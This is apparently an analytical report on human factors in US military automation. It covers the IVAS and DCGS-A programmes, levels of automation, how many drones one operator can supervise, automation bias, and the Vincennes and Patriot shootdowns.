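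The Army kept buying headsets while Microsoft redesigned them as version 1.2. The Army planned to buy 5,000 of version 1.0, with better reliability, and 5,000 of version 1.1, with a better low-light sensor. It never ran an operational test of version 1.1. In April 2025, according to DOT&E, the Army cancelled the planned assessment of version 1.2, approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril and dropped its plans to field any version.

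GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in July 2026 that the Army had produced almost 10,000 headsets that would stay in storage. An Army evaluation had found them hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, and version 1.2 hadn't adequately fixed the weight on soldiers' helmets or the poor performance in low light. GAO credited the programme with collecting user feedback from start to finish, but that feedback didn't decide what the Army bought.

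Poor fit was probably not the only reason for the cancellation. According to Legis1, an Army spokesperson said the headsets were cancelled because they were too expensive to produce at scale. The two reasons are compatible, since the cost is harder to justify when soldiers prefer the equipment they already have.

Poor fit therefore delayed the main trial by about eight months, forced two redesigns and helped to end the programme, but it did not stop thousands of unwanted headsets from being made. The Army is still pursuing the idea, and has awarded Anduril $159 million and a start-up called Rivet $195 million to develop prototypes of a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril has also built its own headset, EagleEye, with the battery in the chest plate to reduce strain on soldiers' necks.

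The complaints about nausea and neck pain led to a different headset, but they gave nobody a reason to automate less, and the new headset may do more for its wearer. Anduril had already planned to connect IVAS to its Lattice software, which uses AI to detect, track and classify nearby objects. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the successor to IVAS might be used to fly very small drones.

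### The DCGS-A intelligence system

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army, or DCGS-A, is software that intelligence analysts use to combine reports and sensor data into a picture of the enemy. By 2012 the Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on it.

Testers judge whether a unit can do its job with such a system (effectiveness), whether people can use it and keep it running in the field (suitability), and whether it withstands attack, including hacking (survivability). After a laboratory test, DOT&E judged the software mature enough to enter production but recommended better training and reliability. After a field test in May and June 2012, however, the Army's own testers called the system "effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable", according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). DOT&E found that it failed on all three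 criteria.

The Army kept the system, but it removed the part that handled top-secret material, fixed the critical security problems and named the result Release 1, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*. These changes improved the software but also reduced what it had to do.

Release 2 had a field test at Fort Bliss in May 2015. DOT&E judged it effective, with adequate training, but users rated its usability "low-marginal". The unit had trained on it at three events beforehand. Heavy training can make up for an awkward design, and HSI allows this, but the Army has to pay for the training again with each new group of analysts.

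Meanwhile, some users had come to prefer commercial products. In 2018 the Army tested two vendors' versions of a replacement component for battalions and chose one. Soldiers found it user-friendly and useful, according to DOT&E, although their unit hadn't trained together long enough to fit it into its routines. The Army fixed the problems found in the test and began to field the component. The users' dislike of the official system had an effect because they could compare it with commercial products and the Army let vendors compete.

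In 2022 DOT&E refused to approve the Army's plan for testing the next component because the Army couldn't collect and analyse the data properly. DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Army had instead run a less formal test, which was inadequate for measuring performance, and had made the software available to users anyway.

Poor fit with its users led to changes in DCGS-A but did not stop it. It is hard to say how much poor fit delayed the system, because the 2012 failures also involved security and reliability. As with IVAS, the remedy was better software rather than giving the work back to people.

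### What acquisition reform changed

In 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an overhaul of the Pentagon's acquisition system so that it could buy weapons faster. He also ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the services had used to define and approve what new equipment must do.

That matters because JCIDS was one of the main ways human factors entered a programme. Its manual called for planners to address HSI when they analysed a need. Its documents could also set measurable requirements for testers to check equipment against, such as a control station that fits the central 90% of the men and women who will use it.

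The HSI rules themselves seem to have survived. The Pentagon has updated its *Human Systems Integration* page since adopting Department of War as a second name in September 2025, and the page still cites Instruction 5000.95 and the same goal of performance and cost. Managers therefore still have the duty, but they have lost the process that specified where to record it. The new requirements process could specify this again or leave it to each programme.

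Ratanaphruks is hopeful about the reforms because the old process often reduced human factors to paperwork for occasional reviews, and quicker cycles give users more chances to change a design. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) also favours frequent new versions and constant contact with users, but notes that the Pentagon has so far carried out almost none of GAO's recommendations on the subject.

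IVAS was already on a fast acquisition route, with frequent prototypes and soldiers involved at every stage, so speed alone would not have saved it. The Army could have set a minimum acceptance rating from soldiers and refused to buy thousands of headsets until IVAS reached it. A faster acquisition system needs such a threshold more than the old one did, because it can reach the production decision before soldiers' complaints have had any effect.

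## How is work divided between people and machines, and how many machines can one person direct?

The rules on human systems integration require managers to work out how many operators a system needs, so managers must first decide what the machine will do. The number of machines one person can direct depends mainly on how long each machine can work unattended, and therefore on how much its designers let it decide.

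### From a list to a scale

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long afterwards, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. An engineer could use the list to assign each task in a job to whichever did it better.

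Parts of the list are out of date, since sensors can now pick up far fainter signals than people can. A deeper problem is that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, as *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out. A gunner whose robot now aims the gun must check the robot's aim, which takes a different skill.

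In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale with ten levels of automation:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
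7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the person is on the loop only if they can still stop what happens next.

The scale gives a whole system one number, although a machine may do nearly all of one task and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table shows these levels for the invented air-defence crew, first when it approves each shot and then in automatic mode.

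| Function | Crew approves each shot | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the radar searches and tracks by itself | High |
| Analysing it | High: the computer identifies missiles and predicts their paths | High |
| Deciding | Level 5: the computer proposes a shot and waits | Level 6 or 7: the computer picks shots under rules the crew accepted |
| Acting | High: the system launches and guides the interceptor | High |

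The two modes differ only in whether the crew or the machine decides to fire. But even a crew that approves every shot gets all its information about the target from the machine. If the machine labels an airliner as a missile, a crew of four with ten seconds to decide is unlikely to discover the error.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation by their effects on people, including mental workload, complacency, loss of skill and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. For risky decisions in air traffic control, they advised that the computer should at most recommend one option. In the air-defence example, following that advice would let at least four of the eight missiles through. The model makes this consequence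 of keeping the decision with the crew easy to see, but someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

### Why the Defense Science Board dropped the levels

By 2012 the Pentagon had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy", and War on the Rocks observed that different writers' levels rarely agreed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, advised the Pentagon to abandon the levels. The board thought they focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator worked together.

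It also thought the levels misdescribed real machines. They suggest that machine intelligence comes in distinct steps and that a vehicle can stay on one step for a whole mission. In practice, one system can be at several levels at once, as in the invented infantry platoon, and the division of work can change between take-off, search and attack.

Instead of levels, the board wanted designers to examine who in the chain of command each function affects, how the division of work changes during the mission, and what an improvement in one place makes worse elsewhere. For example, a drone that flies home by itself when it loses its radio link saves its operator work in an emergency. But the mission commander, who was relying on the drone's pictures, now has to fill the gap they leave, and ten drones that lose their links together may all arrive at the landing site at once.

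One trade-off the board lists is between precision and resilience. Software tuned for situations its designers understood is more precise in those situations, but it is more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. The board linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire.

The board still favoured automation. It complained that the Pentagon underused proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, and it hoped better designs would let one person operate several vehicles.

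Its objection to giving a vehicle one level for a whole mission doesn't refute the model from 2000, which scores functions separately and could also score each phase of a mission separately. The complaint about attention is harder to answer, because an engineer couldn't work out from the air-defence table what the crew would need to see to approve a shot sensibly.

### Designing for interdependence

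Matthew Johnson and colleagues published a method called coactive design in 2014. Designers using it break a job into small tasks and work out what the machine can do alone on each task and how a person could help. They then repeat the analysis with the roles reversed. The useful result is a list of what the person and the machine must each be able to see, predict and influence in the other.

Here is part of such an analysis for an invented robot that approaches a house ahead of an infantry squad.

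| Task | What the robot can do | How a soldier can help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the house | All of it, with occasional mistakes | Warn it about a ditch missing from its map | A way to mark hazards on a shared map |
| Find people in the doorway | Most of it, but less reliably in smoke | Check doubtful detections | Live video and a display of the software's confidence |
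| Judge whether a person is a fighter | Report whether it detects a weapon | Make the judgment | A clear picture, enough time and a robot that waits |

Fitts's method would assign driving to the robot and end there. Coactive design adds the shared map, because a machine may do a task better with help even if it can do it alone. Coactive design also shows that the soldier can make the final judgment only if the robot waits and its camera works, a dependence that a level of automation does not show.

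Army researchers Lane and Rexwinkle (2023) take a similar approach in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*. They say the problem is typically framed as "Who gets what job?" and propose treating the links between soldiers and machines as relationships that change over time. Part of their programme aims to let soldiers retrain a machine in the field, without an expert, when the enemy or terrain changes.

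In 2013, Johnson's team used coactive design and won a simulated-robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. We can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The analysis also takes a lot of work, and its entries are the designer's estimates, which can be wrong about the machine and the soldier.

Human-centred design also cannot give the crew more time. With eight missiles to deal with in 40 seconds, the crew would probably have to contribute before the attack, by marking airliner routes, setting the rules for automatic fire and changing those rules as traffic changes. This work would help, but nobody would be judging the individual shots.

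### Can high automation and high human control coexist?

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of a single scale, and that a good design can be high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer picks the subject and the moment and can override the settings. An airbag is highly automatic and leaves the driver no control, which is right because no driver could react in time. A piano gives the player full control with very little automation.

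The argument works well for some military machines. If a drone flies itself and keeps its camera on a lorry, its operator can give full attention to whether the lorry is a lawful target. Automation here increases the operator's control over the most important decision.

The main objection is that the two dimensions stop being independent when people lose track of what the machine is doing. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that in novel situations, operators of highly automated systems can be unable to tell whether the automation is working correctly. They then don't know when to press the stop button, even though it still works. A photographer can look at a picture and take another if it is wrong, but an operator can't undo a missile strike.

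Shneiderman could answer that a button nobody can use well doesn't count as control, so such a weapon never had both high automation and high control. That is fair, but it weakens the claim to saying that the two can coexist for some tasks, and that a designer has to show this for each one.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct at once without performance falling. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain that researchers want to calculate it because testing a human-robot team under every possible condition would be expensive, slow and ultimately impossible.

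Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and that helping it takes 20 seconds. While it flies alone, the operator can help six other drones for 20 seconds each. The first drone then needs attention again, so the operator can direct seven:

fan-out = 1 + (time alone ÷ attention time) = 1 + (120 ÷ 20) = 7

This operator works without a break and notices every problem the moment it arises. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to make the estimate more realistic. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each request waits 15 seconds, the result falls by more than a third:

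fan-out = 1 + 120 ÷ (20 + 15) ≈ 4.4

Since nobody can direct 0.4 of a drone, the practical answer is four.

Workload is another reason to plan for fewer than seven drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator with seven drones is busy all the time, and one with five spends 100 seconds of every 140 helping them, or 71%. Staying within 70% therefore also limits the operator to four drones, even with no waiting.

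Both formulas give an upper limit, and they depend on assumptions that combat often breaks:

- **The machines are alike.** A helicopter drone and a ground robot need different kinds of help, and switching between them takes thought.
- **The machines are independent.** If one drone finds the enemy, the operator may have to redirect all the others.
- **Requests are spread out.** A gust of wind, a jammed radio channel or an ambush can make every machine need help in the same minute.
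- **The times are stable.** A tired operator takes longer than 20 seconds, and a drone in a city may not last 120 seconds alone.

The requests in the air-defence example all arrive together, so an average over a quiet day would be no use in assessing it. The independence assumption can also make the formula overstate the operator's workload. If one command sends 20 drones to search a street, the operator gives each drone far less attention than the formula assumes.

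### Missiles and four drones

Early experiments on directing several weapons at once used small numbers. In a 2007 study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, operators redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets, much as controllers can redirect the Block IV Tomahawk, and coped with up to 12 missiles. Missiles suit this arrangement because they fly themselves, leaving the operator little to do except choose a target.

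Cummings and Mitchell tested a more complicated job, in which 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the participants were serving officers or officers in training. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

The participants used four versions of the software, with three people assigned to each. One version showed the schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

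Waiting time cut the calculated fan-out, the number of drones one operator can direct, by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut came with the most automated version, so giving the computer the routine firing decisions helped. But operators still failed to notice drones that needed a new plan, and in the busier sessions these lapses accounted for 72% of all waiting time.

The software that gave advice did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, neglected the drones, and did not effectively control even the four they had. Considering a computer's suggestions takes attention, so moving up one level of automation can increase a person's work.

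The ranking of the four designs is uncertain because only three people used each version. The capacities were calculated by putting measured times into the formula, and nobody in the experiment tried to direct five or ten drones. The finding about unnoticed problems is better supported because it appeared under every version of the software.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA tested much larger numbers of machines in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. For the final exercise in November 2021, two industrial teams brought swarms of small drones and wheeled robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell. Printed tags around the town represented enemies, civilians, bombs and clues, and the robots simulated combat by exchanging Bluetooth signals with some of the tags.

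Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied the team led by Raytheon BBN, to which they belonged. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset started a prepared plan, then issued "tactics" such as searching the outside of a building. Software chose suitable robots for each tactic. The robots found their own routes, tried to get themselves out of traffic jams and flew home when their batteries ran low. Adams compared the commander's job to choosing a play and making minor adjustments, according to The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

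Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the surrounding noise. An algorithm used these data to estimate overall workload every five seconds. It produced 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, and 377 of them (3.1%) counted as overload. Eight of the shifts had at least one moment of overload.

Workload varied considerably around the average. On the day dignitaries visited, the team tried to keep as many of its 91 real vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload. The commander had begun to clear traffic jams by hand instead of waiting for the robots to resolve them. After the visitors left, the share of estimates indicating overload fell to about 5%.

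The longest overload in the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, but the system did not carry out the tactics the commander was building by hand, which made the vehicles harder to command than a hundred working ones.

One of the commanders later described feeling "red lined" when they constantly had to build tactics by hand and couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles. In one shift the software mixed up real and simulated drones. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones individually, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered staff on the ground.

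This is good evidence that one person can set a large swarm in motion and keep it busy. It is weaker evidence about how hard the work is for an ordinary soldier:

- There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017.
- Many of the robots were simulated. On the main days of the exercise the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 virtual ones.
- The headset left no way to track the commanders' eyes, so visual workload, probably a large part of this job, came from an average in an older model.
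- Other people prepared the robots, changed batteries, watched for accidents and helped to decide which tactics to use.

The tags matter most for decisions about using weapons. A robot that reads a printed code learns exactly what the code stands for, while a drone over a real town would send back ambiguous pictures of people. The trial therefore did little to test whether anyone could judge what the robots should attack, although it did test whether a commander could direct a hundred of them.

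The other team, from Northrop Grumman, reached a higher number of vehicles per operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one operator who used a laptop and a mouse to run 174 real vehicles at once by drawing areas and routes on a map. One opening plan used nine tactics to send out every available vehicle. In one run, a swarm of 100 robots detected 600 tags in about 20 minutes.

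That operator worked with a commander who decided what to do, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, a field officer who ran operations on the ground, and eight or nine support staff. Counting all of them gives about 14 vehicles per person, rather than 174. The swarm mostly did reconnaissance, because the ground robots couldn't find their position precisely enough to enter buildings. The team did not formally study the operator's workload or performance.

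A laboratory study suggests that the number of machines an operator had a moment ago also matters. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to find the task at least as hard as if its size had not changed. Small increases felt relatively easy, but accuracy fell after a jump of eight drones.

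The effects were modest, and watching coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from commanding a unit. Hunt and colleagues also expect software to do most of the monitoring in practice. Still, the result gives planners a reason to doubt that an overloaded operator recovers as soon as a few drones crash or return home. It also fits the paper's wider point that fan-out varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

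### Why higher ratios need more discretion

A US defence intelligence reference paper, *Cognitive limits on simultaneous control of multiple unmanned spacecraft*, once put one person's limit at 16 craft for only choosing destinations, seven for moderately complex piloting and four for complex craft of different types. The OFFSET operators went far beyond these numbers because software chose the vehicles and routes and responded to obstacles, which left the operators fewer decisions per robot.

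The fan-out formula shows how much work a force must hand over to its robots. When each robot still needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, one person can direct 100 only if each can work alone for 33 minutes. If the robots can work alone for only 120 seconds, the operator must deal with each request in 1.2 seconds. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), another product of the OFFSET programme, describes a way to lengthen the time robots can work alone. The operator marks the areas that matter on a tablet, and the robots divide up the search by exchanging messages.

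Letting a machine search is much less serious than letting it attack, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose an armed drone finds a possible target every two minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge it. One operator can then direct five drones. A clearer display that halved the judging time would raise that to nine. But if the drones could attack anything that clearly matched an approved description and referred only doubtful cases to the operator, say once every 20 minutes, the same operator could direct 41.

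Human-centred design can lead a force towards that last arrangement. When testers find that operators with ten drones are overloaded, the programme must relieve them. If its managers have already promised ten drones per soldier, they can only do this by making the drones need the operator's input less often. This respects the operators' limits but leaves them with fewer decisions.

A force can also reduce its operators' workload by buying fewer machines or attacking more slowly. It can automate flying and navigation while people still choose the targets, but this helps only until the targets alone take up all of an operator's time. Another option is to add operators. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (2023), Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson describe several operators sharing a pool of drones, but note that many questions remain open about how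 those operators would work together.

In OFFSET's last shift, two commanders split the Raytheon team's half of the town, and the one whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded. But the other commander had launched the main plan, and network failures stopped much of the activity, so it is hard to tell how much dividing the work helped.

Adding operators requires money and positions, and the US Army expects to have neither to spare. Lane and Rexwinkle compare the Abrams tank, which has a crew of four, with a future armoured force that would have fewer than one soldier per system, counting drones and software agents as systems. They expect the ratio of soldiers to systems to keep falling as the Army fields more systems. If soldiers still have to approve every target, the force can attack only as fast as they can judge targets, however many machines it has.

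## What happens to human judgment when people supervise automation, and can design protect it?

Supervising automation tends to weaken the judgment supervisors are there to provide. People get less practice, their attention fades, they lose track of the situation, and they start to accept the machine's output without much checking or to ignore it. Design can repair some of this, most convincingly through small changes such as putting a crucial number on the screen a commander is already watching. It can do little for a crew that has only seconds to decide and no information beyond what the machine already has.

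According to the International Committee of the Red Cross paper *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a person "on the loop", who supervises a system and can override it, needs situational awareness and enough time and a working means to intervene. Calculations of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, deal mostly with time, but awareness is harder to provide.

### The ironies of automation

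The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), comes from industrial plants. In it, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are often hard, and the operators get little support in doing them.

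Operators who supervise automation lose the practice they need to take over from it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a computer do this may have become a novice again. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and a novice is poorly prepared for that.

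For the invented air-defence crew, this means the computer classifies all the easy radar tracks and leaves the crew the strange ones. The crew then has to judge those after weeks without judging an ordinary track.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators wouldn't have. In a 2025 paper summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, Major Justin Gates describes a comparable danger in flying, using the crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after a sudden loss of airspeed data, and the pilots were poorly prepared to take manual control so abruptly.

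Bainbridge's last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. This complicates the savings expected from human systems integration (HSI). A programme that counts the operators it no longer needs should also count the hours of practice the remaining ones need because the machine does their daily work.

### Fading attention and lost awareness

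People are bad at watching for rare events, even when they try hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Industrial plants therefore use alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

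Choosing people who sustain attention well helps a little. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that some people do this better than others. But even with good selection and training, error rates rise the longer people spend on repetitive or supervisory work.

Attention is only the first part of situation awareness. In the standard account that Puscas uses, a person has to perceive what is there, understand what it means and then project what will happen next. A good screen can quickly show what is there, but understanding and projection take longer. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A soldier who reaches a screen with 40 seconds left has far less time to understand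 the situation before deciding.

Automation also frees people to do other tasks, which can reduce their awareness of the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who used either technology while doing other tasks had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Armed forces often want automation so that one soldier can watch a robot while doing another job.

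Bainbridge's hardest irony applies even to an operator who is rested, alert and well trained. Organisations often install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster, and with more information, than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the person can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

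This conclusion is too strong when the person has information the computer lacks. An officer who knows an airliner is due at 9:10 can correct a radar computer without repeating its calculations. So supervisors are more useful when they have a separate source of evidence than when they see only a tidied version of the computer's evidence.

### What higher automation did in 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether more automation brings a larger penalty when it fails. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers gave effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. A score of +1 would mean that every increase in automation came with a higher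 result.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and a somewhat lighter workload, but also with worse awareness and worse recovery from failure. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further.

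The penalty was largest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Headquarters software that recommends a target is helping to choose an action, even if a person approves every strike, while software that only identifies and tracks vehicles is helping people understand the situation.

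There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Ranks show how consistently people did worse, but not how much worse. Participants in most of the experiments were students, and the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six. Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, since they regard such systems as essentially unpredictable. The direction of the trade-off is still plausible because it matches Bainbridge's account of industrial plants, but nobody could use the table to calculate how a missile crew will perform.

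### Automation bias and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

Suppose the invented headquarters cell receives 1,000 target recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 20 wrong targets get through, but if they catch only 20%, 80 get through. A person approves every strike in both cases, so both satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

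Careful checking also takes time. If a proper review takes nine minutes and a quick look takes one, careful reviewers need 150 hours for the whole list and quick ones need about 17. The extra 133 hours prevent 60 wrong strikes, or one for every two hours and 13 minutes of added work. Avoiding a strike on the wrong house is well worth that time, but a headquarters under attack may not have it.

Distrust also causes errors. Reviewers who are suspicious of everything might catch 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations but also reject 270 of the 900 correct ones. In an air-defence unit, some of those rejected recommendations would be warnings about real missiles.

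If a better machine gets only ten of the 1,000 recommendations wrong, reviewers may relax and catch only 20% of the errors. Eight wrong targets then get through, fewer than the 20 that careful reviewers of the worse machine missed. So there can still be a case for automating even when supervision is complacent, but it would be misleading to credit human review with the result, since the reviewers removed only two errors in 1,000 recommendations.

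### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft as belonging to their own country or to an adversary.

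In most rounds, people then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, experience and familiarity. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers trust it more without improving their judgment.

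The 16% figure may be unreliable because few people scored near the top of the index. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 got both knowledge questions fully right. In addition, the main measure counts any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a low rate could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

A bigger problem is that participants weren't good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, even with unobscured pictures and no time limit. This is little better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason military personnel would do this task differently. But trained soldiers should have more judgment of their own to lose, so the experiment is better evidence about novices than about a missile crew.

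### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers and displays. Puscas blames the disaster on a poor display and overconfidence in Aegis. The official inquiry partly supports the first explanation but suggests nearly the opposite of the second.

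Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launch. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

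The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft answer a ship's electronic queries with codes, and the airliner sent only a type of code that any aircraft can use. But an operator's equipment also showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, but the range setting for the queries did not move with it. The equipment kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

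Then the crew got the altitude wrong. Aegis tracked the airliner climbing steadily past 12,000 feet, but in the last half minute before the decision, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. Another sailor remembered seeing 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to a moment 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect.

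The ship's staffing and displays made the error harder to catch. The captain had moved the most experienced air-defence officer to the next seat, leaving a less experienced one in charge of the team that tracked aircraft. The senior officer also had to talk on the radio, and passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout on his console. The commanders' large shared screens could not show altitude.

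Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis for information. The crew trusted one another's spoken reports over correct data from the machine. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass.

The American military was investigating itself and found nobody culpable, so its views on blame carry less weight than its data. The altitude data came from the ship's own recordings and contradicted the Pentagon's first public account, which said the aircraft was diving. Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive.

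### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a good example of people relying too much on automation. They appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the Patriot's radar.

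The Defense Science Board (2005) investigated the Patriot batteries and, according to SpaceNews, concluded that they had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The system for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. A crew that doubted the machine therefore had little independent evidence to check it against.

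Puscas adds that the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They also lacked training for such a complicated system, according to Puscas. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, concluded from experience with such systems that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The danger was not new in 2003. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. The people who bought and managed the system were responsible for that failure, rather than the crews.

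| Source of error | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Radar data were accurate | Misidentified friendly aircraft, and could not combine data from other sensors |
| Display and controls | No altitude on the large screens, and a query range that did not follow the selected aircraft | Confusing and sometimes incorrect displays |
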